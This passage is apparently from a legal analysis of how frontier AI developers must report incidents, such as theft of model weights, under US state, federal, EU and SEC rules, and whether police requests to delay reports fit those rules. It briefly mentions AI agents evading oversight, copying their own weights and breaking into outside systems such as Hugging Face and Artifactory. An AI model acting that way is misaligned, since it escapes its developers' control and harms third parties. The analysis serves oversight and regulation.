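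For a first violation, each state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million, or $3 million altogether. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million), so the total would be at most 0.6 percent of Alder's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but these provisions set no penalty for failing to do so. A large developer might decide to pay sums this small to keep a good relationship with the FBI.

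Large developers must also publish a framework for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and they can be penalized separately for breaking it. If Alder's framework promises prompt reports to the state, Alder could be penalized both for reporting late and for breaking its framework. Alder also can't guarantee the silence it has promised. In California and Illinois, developers may not stop employees who manage these risks from telling the state attorney general about a violation. Members of the public can report incidents to the state too.

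All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including while Alder waits to report. According to the Reuters explainer, the Federal Trade Commission could also pursue a company that conceals known security weaknesses or misstates its safeguards. An FBI request to stay quiet about a theft does not permit Alder to assure customers that its weights are secure.

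Alder could argue that it acted in good faith, but the laws' good-faith exceptions cover misleading statements, not late reports. It has a better chance of reducing the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was. A written FBI request that gives a reason and an end date would be much stronger evidence than a remembered phone call, and might persuade an attorney general to seek a smaller penalty or not to sue.

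SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. A request to delay a report doesn't trigger either exception on its own, because it is neither a law nor a contract. The contract exception could matter to a developer that works for a defence or intelligence agency, if its contract forbids disclosure of certain incidents. A clause that allowed confidential reports to other governments would not create a strict conflict. The New York and Illinois laws have no matching exception for federal contracts.

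### Whether telling the police counts

For most critical safety incidents, notifying the FBI doesn't satisfy the duty to report. California requires a report to its Office of Emergency Services, and the other two states name their own recipients.

Under the emergency rule, by contrast, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must disclose it to "an authority", which may be any law enforcement agency that has jurisdiction and is appropriate for the incident. If Alder believes the thief is about to poison someone else, telling the FBI within 24 hours should satisfy that rule.

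It is less clear whether the emergency rule also removes the need for the 15-day report. SB 53 makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the emergency rule. On one reading, the emergency rule replaces the ordinary one, so a developer that has told the FBI does not have to report to the state as well. The Assembly committee's analysis supports this reading. It says the developer reports within 15 days "unless" the threat is imminent, when it reports to law enforcement within 24 hours. On the other reading, "subject to" only settles conflicts between the two rules, and both reports are required because a developer can easily make both. The second reading fits the rest of the law better, because the Office of Emergency Services has to review incidents and summarise them each year, and it could not do so if the most urgent ones were reported only to law enforcement.

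New York copied California's ambiguous wording. Illinois left out "subject to", so its law clearly requires developers to make both the emergency disclosure and the 72-hour report. Until a court or regulator resolves the ambiguity in California and New York, the safe course there is to tell the police and also file with the state.

Filing on time also avoids most of the conflict with the FBI. Alder can send each state a few plain sentences, explain that an investigation is under way, and ask officials not to share the report before the arrest. Because these reports are confidential, the main remaining risk to the investigation is a leak.

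A delay clause could still enter state law indirectly, through a federal standard. California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own, and Illinois must designate any that meets its conditions. A developer that opts into the federal standard complies with state law by meeting it. If that standard allowed the FBI to postpone a report, the postponement might apply under state law too. New York requires a copy of each federal report when the federal report is filed, so its copy would also be delayed. State officials would first have to decide that a standard with such an exception was still equivalent to theirs.

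### Proposals to widen reporting

Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require developers to know too much before they report. A developer may need an investigation to learn whether a model deceived it or whether an incident shows greater catastrophic risk, but reports are supposed to prompt that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would make stolen weights and loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt. More generally, they would base the duty to report on whether an incident reveals something new about a model's capabilities or about security failures.

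A broader definition of incidents would mean more reports, but this would add little work under laws that require only a date and a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena propose keeping the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures and letting regulators adjust the scope as they learn which incidents matter. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because a brief report on the Hugging Face breach would not have explained how secure the test environment was or whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

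Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI makes seven recommendations. Mandatory reporting would extend to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious incidents would be investigated independently. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, and plan and carry out repairs that the rest of the industry could learn from. Kara also suggests trying out safe harbours, which would shield developers from some consequences of what they report, to encourage them to be open early.

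In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) focus more on making SB 53 work. They urge California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they consider how to sort that information one of the state's important early choices. Chen has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

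Kara's seven recommendations include no rule for police requests to delay reports, but they would make one more necessary. Today a developer whose weights are stolen can usually agree to an FBI request for delay without breaking a frontier AI law, because no report is due. If every theft had to be reported within 72 hours, the request would conflict with the deadline in the cases where police are most likely to be looking for a thief. Safe harbours would help only if they covered late reports as well as candid ones.

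### Bills in Congress

When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, he said Congress should pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Two House bills include some similar provisions.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. Developers of designated models would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of learning of an incident, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, an unofficial summary. The bill covers dangerous behaviour and security failures, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. The Commerce Department would designate the models and alert congressional leaders and committee chairs to the most serious incidents within 48 hours, PYMNTS reported in *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.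 In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed one sponsor, no amendments and a referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

An informal delay would cost far more under Moran's penalties, which are up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counted as a separate offence. Alder's report would be due on 19 May. If Alder waited for the arrest on 1 June, the report would be 13 days late and Alder could owe up to $26 million, compared with $3 million under the state laws.

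The bill would keep reports from the public, and Rep. Moran's office adds that the government could share them with law enforcement and intelligence agencies where appropriate. These provisions involve law enforcement after the government receives a report and don't provide a way to delay it, though the full bill could contain an exception that the summary omits. The 48-hour alert to Congress could also trouble investigators, since more people would quickly learn of the incident.

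The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, would set a 72-hour deadline for reports. Three of the four triggers for reporting don't require harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Rep. Trahan's office in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the same committee. Because its deadline is short and its triggers are broad, the bill would conflict with police requests for delay more often than Moran's bill would, unless its text provides for such requests.

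### The task force and the October guidance

If the FBI asks a developer not to disclose an incident, the developer may be unable to meet the White House task force's demand for immediate disclosure. The developer could resolve this conflict by telling the task force immediately and the public later, if the task force accepts a private report as disclosure. The task force's demand doesn't change any state deadline, because an executive branch announcement can't amend a state statute.

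The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 is more detailed and covers incidents that the state laws miss. It includes control incidents whether or not anyone is hurt, and near misses that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that copied its own weights to an outside server could fall within the guidance without triggering a reporting deadline under state law. If a person stole the same weights, the theft would fall outside the guidance's definition because the AI system would be the target of the incident, not its source.

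Under the reporting practices summarised in the National Law Review, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. Developers should meet their legal duties to report to CISA and law enforcement, then voluntarily give details to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The summary mentions no exception for cases where police want a developer to wait. Its only guidance on public statements is that developers should share information when and where required, within the applicable timelines. The practices are voluntary, so a developer that waits for an arrest does not break any binding rule in them.

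A developer that delays a report may still have to defend the decision later. The National Law Review's contributors expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, even though the agencies say the practices are not legal guidance. A victim who sued over late notice could point to the advice to notify affected parties, and the developer would need to show why it waited. The recommended practices include keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs and preserving the model's weights, checkpoints and rejected actions as far as an investigation requires. Those records can establish what the agent did and when, but they won't show that an FBI officer asked for the delay unless someone also records the request.

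## What European law allows

A developer that has signed the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI must report a theft of model weights within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The American state laws usually wouldn't require a report of the same theft. Neither the code nor the EU's AI Act has a clause allowing delay for a criminal investigation. EU data protection law allows companies to delay notifying victims in the interests of law enforcement, but not to delay reporting to the regulator. The EU's product security law lets the authority that receives a report hold it back from other authorities.

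### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

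The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 lets providers rely on such a code to show that they comply. Providers that don't sign must still report without undue delay. The code's deadlines closely follow those for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, in *Article 73*, the European Commission's online text of that part of the AI Act.

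| What the incident led to | Code of practice, for the most capable models | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

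The five days start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In a theft, that is normally when it learns that someone has accessed the weights. The code covers both access and transfer, whether by the model itself or by an "unauthorised actor", so incidents involving a spy, a dishonest employee or an agent that copies its own weights would all count. Alder AI, the invented company in the earlier examples, would have to report an intruder who opened the secure storage even if it couldn't tell whether he had copied anything. The same category includes cyberattacks, so a break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face would probably qualify too.

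A developer could still argue that the Act itself does not require a report of a theft that has harmed nobody. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, and its definition covers every result in the table except the cybersecurity breach. The code adds the breach, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority where the two conflict. The Commission could reply that stealing an asset worth billions is serious harm to property. A signatory would also find it awkward to reject a category it had agreed to report.

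The first report must contain more than the "short and plain statement" that American states accept. It must cover the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model, the material showing the model's involvement, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer must also say what it doesn't yet know. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep the documentation for at least five years. A report this detailed could do more damage if it leaked, and each update adds to the risk.

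Article 73 differs because it covers AI products in use. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national product regulator, in the country where the incident happened. That authority must notify the Commission immediately. The provider's first report may be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns. A theft of weights would have to be reported under Article 73 only if a high-risk system then caused one of the listed harms. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so few providers are likely to have to file an Article 73 report before then.

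### Room for a police request

The code's incident rules mention the police only when advising developers to look through police reports for incidents they may have missed. A developer that wanted to delay a report until an arrest would have to rely on two vague phrases. It could argue that a delay is not "undue" if police asked for it in writing and gave a reason and an end date. It could also point out that the code's deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the incident rules and glossary leave undefined.

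Both arguments seem weak for a confidential report, unless investigators suspect that the thief can read the AI Office's files.

Suppose Alder discovers the theft on a Monday and police ask it to tell nobody for three weeks. Its report is due that Saturday, so waiting would make the report 16 days late. The code is voluntary, so missing its deadline is not an offence in itself, but Alder would lose its simplest evidence that it had complied with Article 55. If the Commission found an intentional or negligent breach, it could fine Alder up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that can afford the American states' much smaller penalties might not want to risk a fine of this size.

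Alder can't simply leave out the parts that police consider sensitive either. The code allows a developer to redact a report as far as other EU law requires. National rules on the secrecy of criminal investigations are not EU law, so they don't clearly fit that exception. The provision for missing information covers only facts the developer doesn't have yet, not ones it would rather withhold.

Investigators get more help from Article 78, which binds the officials who receive a report. *Recital 167*, which explains the Act's confidentiality rules, says these officials should protect trade secrets, public and national security, classified information and "the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings". The AI Office therefore has a legal reason to keep quiet about a theft while police prepare an arrest. But Article 78 does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing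 warnings, and it does not set out how police should ask for secrecy or when the secrecy ends.

Alder can raise the matter itself in the part of the report for recommendations to the authorities. It could ask the AI Office to limit who sees the report until a given date, and it could name an officer who can confirm the reason. The AI Office wouldn't have to agree, but it would know about the investigation before deciding whom to tell.

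These rules would also let Alder agree to a police request not to publicize the incident, because Articles 55 and 73 require reports only to authorities. Any duty to tell customers or victims comes from another law or a contract.

Some developers may want to avoid reporting for reasons unrelated to the police, and the Commission has tried to reassure them that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal doubts that this will hold in practice, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission issued a reporting template for general-purpose AI models in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Act legal expected the template to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an official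 could mistake a deliberately early report for a complete account.

### Personal data breaches

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to allowing a delay for police, but only for notices to individuals. An organisation that controls personal data must report a breach to its data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It may supply the details in stages, and must give reasons if it reports late. If the risk to individuals is high, it must also tell them without undue delay, but the law sets no deadline in hours for this.

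Recital 88 of the GDPR says that the rules on breach notices should take account of law enforcement's interests where early disclosure could needlessly hamper an investigation. The breach notification guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, allow an organisation to delay telling individuals if law enforcement advises it and the circumstances justify it. The organisation must tell them promptly once doing so would no longer prejudice the investigation. The guidelines offer no similar delay for the report to the regulator.

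A recital doesn't create a legal exception by itself, and the Board's guidelines aren't binding. National or EU legislation can set firmer rules. Article 23 of the GDPR lets such legislation restrict the duty to notify individuals in order to protect criminal investigations, but not the duty to report to the regulator. The distinction is deliberate, because an incident can be kept confidential when only the regulator knows about it, but not when thousands of customers do.

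If the hospital passwords that Alder's intruder took identify staff or open patient records, the theft is also a personal data breach. If Alder holds the data on the hospital's behalf, it must tell the hospital without undue delay, and the hospital handles notice to the regulator and the patients. The Board's allowance for police covers notice to individuals, so Alder can't use it to justify withholding notice from the hospital. A theft of weights alone might also count as a personal data breach if someone could extract personal information from the model. The Board has said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

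### Passing reports on under the Cyber Resilience Act

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that connect to a device or network, including standalone software such as apps. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents affecting a product's security and actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that a malicious actor has already used. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, state that manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a severe incident, they must send a final report within a month of that notification.

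A theft of weights from a developer's own servers would probably not qualify unless it also compromised a product. It might qualify if the intruder got in through a flaw in the developer's desktop app or gained the ability to tamper with that app. Among AI incidents, this law may more often apply to those in which an agent exploits a flaw in software. If JFrog had learned after 11 September of an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Artifactory, it might have had to report it within a day. That would depend on whether an AI agent counts as a "malicious actor", which the definition leaves open.

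Manufacturers file each report once, on a platform that ENISA runs. The report goes to a national computer security response team and, in most cases, to ENISA at the same time. The national team must then pass it on without delay to its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold. Article 16, which Prighter's *Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2025) reproduces, lets the team postpone this step in exceptional circumstances, particularly when the manufacturer asks. The team needs "justified cybersecurity-related grounds" and may wait only as long as strictly necessary. It must immediately tell ENISA that it is withholding the report, explain why, and say when it expects to pass it on.

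The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) spells out those grounds. When the concern is the content of the report, the risks of sharing it must outweigh the security benefits. Restrictions on handling, such as labels that limit who may see a document, must also be inadequate. In addition, at least one of these conditions must hold:

- The manufacturer expects to provide a fix or other protection within 72 hours. If it doesn't arrive in that time, the team must share the report.
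- The report contains enough to let someone build an attack. The team must share it once a fix or other protection is available.
- The team can tell its counterparts enough to protect themselves while holding back the rest. The full report follows once a fix or other protection is available.
- The team learned of an exploited flaw while acting as an intermediary between the people who found it and the manufacturer. The report must go out when delay is no longer strictly necessary and the parties have agreed to disclosure.

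A team may also withhold a report from a counterpart that has suffered a security incident or can't keep information confidential, and it may stop using the shared platform if the platform has been compromised. In each case, it can wait until the problem is fixed. A pending arrest is not one of the grounds for withholding a report, so a detective who wanted to limit circulation would have to show that sharing the report created a cybersecurity risk.

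A separate provision limits what ENISA sees, but only in the 72-hour notification of an exploited vulnerability. The manufacturer must request the limit, and ENISA says the national team decides whether to accept. The manufacturer must indicate that the known attacks are confined to one country, that sharing would reveal information contrary to that country's essential interests, or that sharing would itself create an imminent high risk. If the request is accepted, ENISA at first gets only a summary. The "essential interests" condition might fit a counter-espionage investigation, but hardly an ordinary criminal one. Descriptions of the law often confuse this provision with the national team's own power to delay, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's New Guidance Confirms the Disclosure Delay Is for Vulnerabilities Only* (2026) points out. ENISA's own FAQ also merges the two.

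Neither power extends the manufacturer's 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines or suspends its separate duty to inform affected users. The law restricts what officials do with a report after they have it.

### Delaying the report or restricting its circulation

In the three weeks before the arrest, Alder can either send the AI Office nothing or send a report by Saturday that the AI Office agrees not to circulate. The public hears nothing either way. Sending nothing keeps the secret among slightly fewer people, but police will usually have told several people themselves, so the advantage is small unless the AI Office is likely to leak.

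Restricting a report's circulation has a much larger advantage over delaying it when the thief may have other targets. If he got into Alder through software that rival developers also use, the AI Office could privately warn them about the software without mentioning the theft. If the office hasn't been told, it can't warn them or judge whether a three-week delay is worth the risk. That decision is then left to the police and to Alder, which may welcome the delay.

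Officials can also limit a restriction to the authority where a leak is likely. A foreign intelligence service that steals model weights may also have broken into a government network in one EU member state. The delegated regulation already addresses a similar danger by letting a national team withhold a report from one compromised counterpart and send it to the others. Delaying the company's report would leave every authority uninformed because one might be compromised.

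Restricting a report also carries risks, because the authorities left out may be in countries where the thief is about to use the model, and they would be unable to prepare for an attack. Sharing part of a report, as the delegated regulation allows, would reduce that problem. It may work less well for AI than for ordinary software, because so few companies build the most capable models. A warning that one of these companies had its model weights stolen, even if it didn't name the company, could set off speculation that reached the thief.

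Delaying the report itself makes sense mainly when sending it to the first recipient could alert the suspect, for example because the suspect works there or can read its systems. Even then, Alder could brief one trusted official in person. That would protect the investigation better than a normal filing and keep the authority better informed than saying nothing. The code does not provide for such a briefing.

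For most thefts of model weights, an on-time report with restricted circulation serves the investigation almost as well as silence and protects other possible victims better. Two European laws each contain part of such a system. The AI Act requires the theft to be reported and officials to protect criminal proceedings, but it doesn't require the AI Office to record why it is withholding a report or when it will share it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires national teams that withhold a report to tell ENISA why and when they will share it, but it doesn't accept a criminal investigation as a reason. Its reporting platform opened only in September 2026, so it is too early to know how often the teams will use their power to delay or how closely ENISA will question them.

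## The US securities rule and its use by AT&T and F5

American securities law has a delay clause that suits a theft of model weights better than anything in the AI laws. A company can use it only with the Attorney General's permission. At least two companies have used it. AT&T did so in 2024, after a hacker copied its customers' call records, and F5 did so in 2025, after an intruder copied its source code. The F5 case is the closest precedent for stolen weights.

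### What the rule requires

Listed companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular financial reports. Under Item 1.05 of the form, a company that decides a cybersecurity incident is material has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the business. An incident counts as material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable shareholder's decision about whether to invest.

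The company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ, FBI Issue Guidance on SEC Cyber Disclosure* (2023) explains, but the rule doesn't set a number of days. A developer that has just found an intruder in its network may need weeks to learn whether the intruder took the model weights or only some email, but it may also welcome the uncertainty as a reason to put off the decision.

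The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event on or through the company's systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. Copying a model's weights clearly qualifies, but a control incident may not. When Google's Gemini broke into three companies during testing, it mostly endangered those companies' systems, and nothing public suggests enough harm to matter to Google's shareholders. The definition fits better when an agent takes over part of its developer's own network, as OpenAI's agents did with the Artifactory software store. Even then, a listed developer could decide that the event wasn't material.

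### Which AI developers it covers

The SEC (2023) rule applies to companies that must report under the Securities Exchange Act, which in practice means companies whose shares or bonds the public can buy. These include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Foreign companies listed in the United States make similar disclosures on a different form, according to the *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) by the securities industry association SIFMA and other trade groups.

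Anthropic filed for a sale of shares in October 2026, but Item 1.05 would apply to it only once the registration statement takes effect, normally just before trading starts. From then on, Anthropic would have four business days to disclose a theft of weights that it found material, and it could ask for a delay.

A theft of the weights in the weeks before the sale would be harder to handle if the FBI wanted it kept secret. Item 1.05 would not yet apply, so neither would its delay clause. But the prospectus for the shares must not mislead buyers by leaving out important facts, so Anthropic would probably have to disclose the theft or postpone the sale. A sudden postponement might alert the thief anyway.

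The rule can also affect a private developer through its suppliers. A listed cloud company may store the developer's weights, and a break-in on its servers could be the cloud company's incident too. The cloud company would have to file only if the break-in was material to its own shareholders.

The SEC does not appear to have changed Item 1.05 in 2026, though it is under pressure to. On 10 April, five banking and securities trade associations asked the agency to rescind the item or narrow it significantly, according to the blog Free Writings. The agency already had a joint petition to rescind it, which drew letters from manufacturers, a bank and consumer groups, according to the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025). A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, dated 23 November 2026, describes disclosure proposals on executive pay, the frequency of financial reports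 and company size categories, but does not list Item 1.05 among them. The proposals would also lighten newly listed companies' duties for at least five years, but the law firm's examples concern audits and pay, not incident reports.

If the SEC did rescind Item 1.05, the delay clause would disappear too, because there would be no filing to delay. A developer could then often wait until its next regular report to mention a theft. Another SEC proposal would let companies publish two regular reports a year instead of four. Under these changes, a company could much more easily comply with an FBI request for silence, and no official would have to approve it.

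### Getting a delay

A company that wants to postpone its filing goes through the FBI.

1. The company sends its request to the FBI, directly or through another agency such as the Secret Service or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It gives the date of the incident, the exact time it found the incident material, how the intruder got in, what he affected, any suspects, and the state of repairs. It also says whether it has asked before.
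2. The FBI checks that the company is publicly traded and made the request at the same time as its materiality decision. It searches its own records on the incident. The bureau's policy allows two hours for all this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.
3. The FBI refers the request to the Department of Justice, with its own assessment of whether disclosure on the normal schedule would be dangerous.
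4. The Attorney General, or an official acting for him, decides. If he approves a delay, the Department writes to the SEC, stating how long it lasts. It also tells the company which parts of the filing the delay covers.

All of this has to happen within the four business days. SEC staff (2017, since updated) say in their answers on Form 8-K that asking for a delay does not change the deadline. If the Attorney General refuses or doesn't reply in time, the company must file. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore advises companies to prepare the disclosure while they wait for an answer.

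The Department of Justice wants companies to bring the facts to the FBI "well before" they have finished deciding whether an incident is material. But the FBI's request form warns that it will deny a request if the company doesn't submit the information immediately after making that decision. A company can follow both instructions by talking to the FBI early and sending the formal request as soon as it has decided. The SEC's staff say that consulting the Department doesn't by itself make an incident material.

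A company that uses the form also agrees that the FBI may use its answers in investigations and share them as the law requires. A developer whose poor security let the thief in would be admitting this in writing to a law enforcement agency.

An agency can also start the process by recommending a delay period to the Department once the company has agreed to wait. An agency that disagrees with a refusal can send more evidence. The guidelines describe no appeal for the company and "confer no rights or remedies" on anyone.

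The guidelines date from December 2023, and the Department planned to reassess them once CISA finished a separate rule on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure. CISA expected to finish that rule in September 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). The Department now labels its announcement, *Justice Department Issues Guidelines in Response to National Security and Public Safety*, as archived and possibly outdated. The F5 determination came after the page's last update, so the label alone doesn't mean the procedure has lapsed.

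### How long the delay lasts

The Attorney General sets the length of each period of delay, up to a maximum. Suppose Alder AI discovers the theft of its weights on Monday, 1 March 2027, and determines the next day that the theft is material. The table shows the longest delay the company could get.

| Period | What the Attorney General must find | Latest end | Filing due if he grants no more time |
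|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Nothing | None | 8 March |
| First, up to 30 days | Disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety | 7 April | 13 April |
| Second, up to 30 days | The same risk continues | 7 May | 13 May |
| Final, up to 60 days | Extraordinary circumstances, and a continuing substantial risk to national security | 6 July | 12 July |
| Beyond 120 days | Further delay is necessary, and the SEC agrees to an exemptive order | Set by the SEC | Set by the SEC |

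The last column reflects the SEC staff's answer that a company refused more time has four business days after the current period expires to disclose. To get a second period, Alder should ask at least five business days before the first one ends, which would be 31 March. It would have to explain why disclosure was still dangerous and estimate how long the danger would last.

The SEC's rule allows the final 60 days of delay only for national security. If the thief is an ordinary criminal and the FBI wants more time to find him, the delay can last at most 60 days in total. A theft by a foreign intelligence service could qualify for all 120. The Department's guidelines are slightly confusing on this point because one sentence about the final period also mentions public safety, but the guidelines don't have the force of law.

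An exemptive order is an SEC decision to excuse a company from a rule. After 120 days, the Attorney General can say that more delay is needed, but the SEC decides whether to issue an order allowing it. This is the only stage at which the SEC, which is responsible for protecting investors, can refuse a delay.

A delay can also end early. Alder must keep the agency that recommended the delay informed of any new information relevant to the danger. If that agency decides that disclosure has become safe, it must tell the Department immediately. The Department then notifies the SEC and the company in writing if it agrees, and a new four-day deadline begins. If Alder heard on Monday, 15 March that the FBI had made its arrest and the delay was over, its filing would be due that Friday.

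### Whether stolen weights would qualify

The Attorney General's test concerns the danger of disclosing an incident. A foreign state's theft of a powerful model could therefore be a disaster for national security and still not justify a delay, if telling the public would cause no further harm.

Item 1.05 does not require a company to disclose technical details of its defences, planned response or weaknesses if doing so would hinder repairs. A hospital chain, for example, can report a break-in without naming the flaw that caused it. This exemption is less helpful to an AI developer whose model weights are stolen, because the theft is itself the material fact, so the thief will learn from even a vague filing that the company knows.

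Alder's most obvious ground for delay is the planned arrest, but the Department defines that ground narrowly. The operation has to disrupt continuing illegal cyber activity that poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and disclosure has to be a "demonstrable threat or impediment" to the operation's success. Investigators who only hope to identify a suspect don't have an operation to protect. The ground would easily cover the arrest of a thief who is using the stolen model to attack other companies, but would be harder to apply to one who copied the files in a single night and has done nothing since.

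Protecting confidential sources seems a stronger ground for delaying a report when model weights are stolen, because the developer may only be able to learn of a copy on a foreign server from an intelligence agency.

A developer that works for the military might seek a delay on the ground that covers systems holding sensitive government information. The Department counts research done under government contracts as such information, which could cover a model built for an agency. But this ground applies only if disclosure would leave the system or the information open to further attack. Once Alder has fixed the weakness that let the attackers in, announcing the incident can't expose the same weights again.

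Ongoing repairs and unpatched flaws are more temporary grounds for delay, because each ends when the repair or patch is finished. The government can be the one making the repairs, perhaps because the intruder has entered other networks too. After a control incident, an unpatched flaw might be the only ground available.

### How often companies use the clause

There is no public count of delay requests or approvals. Compliance Hub's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* (2025), an unofficial website summary, found that 54 companies made 80 cybersecurity filings on Form 8-K between December 2023 and early 2025. Of those filings, 26 used Item 1.05, including AT&T's. If no other company in that group received a delay, the rate was about one in 26.

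The number of delays could be higher than the two known cases. Item 1.05 doesn't require a company to mention that it had a delay, though most would want to explain why they were filing so long after the incident. Refusals are even harder to count, because a company whose request is refused files on time. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected delays to be rare, and two known cases in nearly three years are consistent with that, but they don't show whether the Department refuses most requests or receives few.

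The dates that AT&T and F5 published also show the earliest that each company's four-business-day deadline could have started. The Attorney General must act before the filing is due, so a company that complied with the rule can't have decided the incident was material more than four business days before the first determination.

| | AT&T | F5 |
|---|---|---|
| Company learns of the incident | 19 April 2024 | 9 August 2025 |
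| Earliest materiality decision consistent with the rule | 3 May (14 days later) | 8 September (30 days later) |
| Justice Department determinations | 9 May and 5 June | 12 September |
| Public filing | 12 July (84 days after learning) | 15 October (67 days after learning) |

### AT&T's call records

AT&T said in its filing that hackers had copied the call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The records covered about six months of 2022 and one day in January 2023. They listed the numbers each customer had been in touch with, but not what anyone said or wrote. For some customers, they also identified phone masts, which can reveal where a person was.

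The filing date is consistent with two full 30-day periods of delay. If AT&T's original deadline was 9 May, 60 days of delay ended on Monday, 8 July, and the company filed four business days later, on Friday, 12 July. The dates suggest that AT&T used all the time it had, but this is only an inference because the company didn't publish the length of either period.

Neither AT&T nor the Department gave a specific reason for the delay. The FBI said at the time that AT&T had contacted it before deciding whether the breach was material, and that the two had discussed possible risks to national security or public safety. It also said that AT&T, the FBI and the Department had worked together through both delays and shared intelligence about the threat. When it filed, AT&T reported that police had caught at least one person.

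A January 2025 Bloomberg report on an internal FBI document may point to a more specific reason for the delays. The bureau believed the stolen records included months of its agents' calls and texts, and it was hurrying to protect informants whose numbers might be among them. Announcing the theft in May 2024 could have alerted whoever held the records to their value. That risk would fit the Department's ground for delays that protect confidential sources. But the report doesn't establish that officials had this worry when they approved the delays.

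If that was the reason, the FBI was a victim of the breach and also had a say in how long the other victims waited to be told. It could start protecting its informants in May, while AT&T's customers, some of whom may also have had contacts to protect, heard nothing until July. Even with a good reason for the delay, the bureau may have been poorly placed to weigh the customers' interest in knowing.

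The determinations covered only the filing to investors. Telecoms law has a separate clause for delaying notice to customers about call records, so Item 1.05(c) can't be the only reason customers had to wait.

### F5's source code

F5 makes products that manage and protect network traffic. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025) attributes a breach of its systems to a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" that had long-term access to them. The intruder reached the environment in which F5 develops BIG-IP, its main product line, and took files containing part of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the files also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment.

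Like model weights, source code is a company's central asset, and a thief keeps it even after the company repairs its network. A government that steals it may also be harder to deter than a criminal. If a foreign intelligence service stole an AI developer's weights, the developer would probably write a filing similar to F5's.

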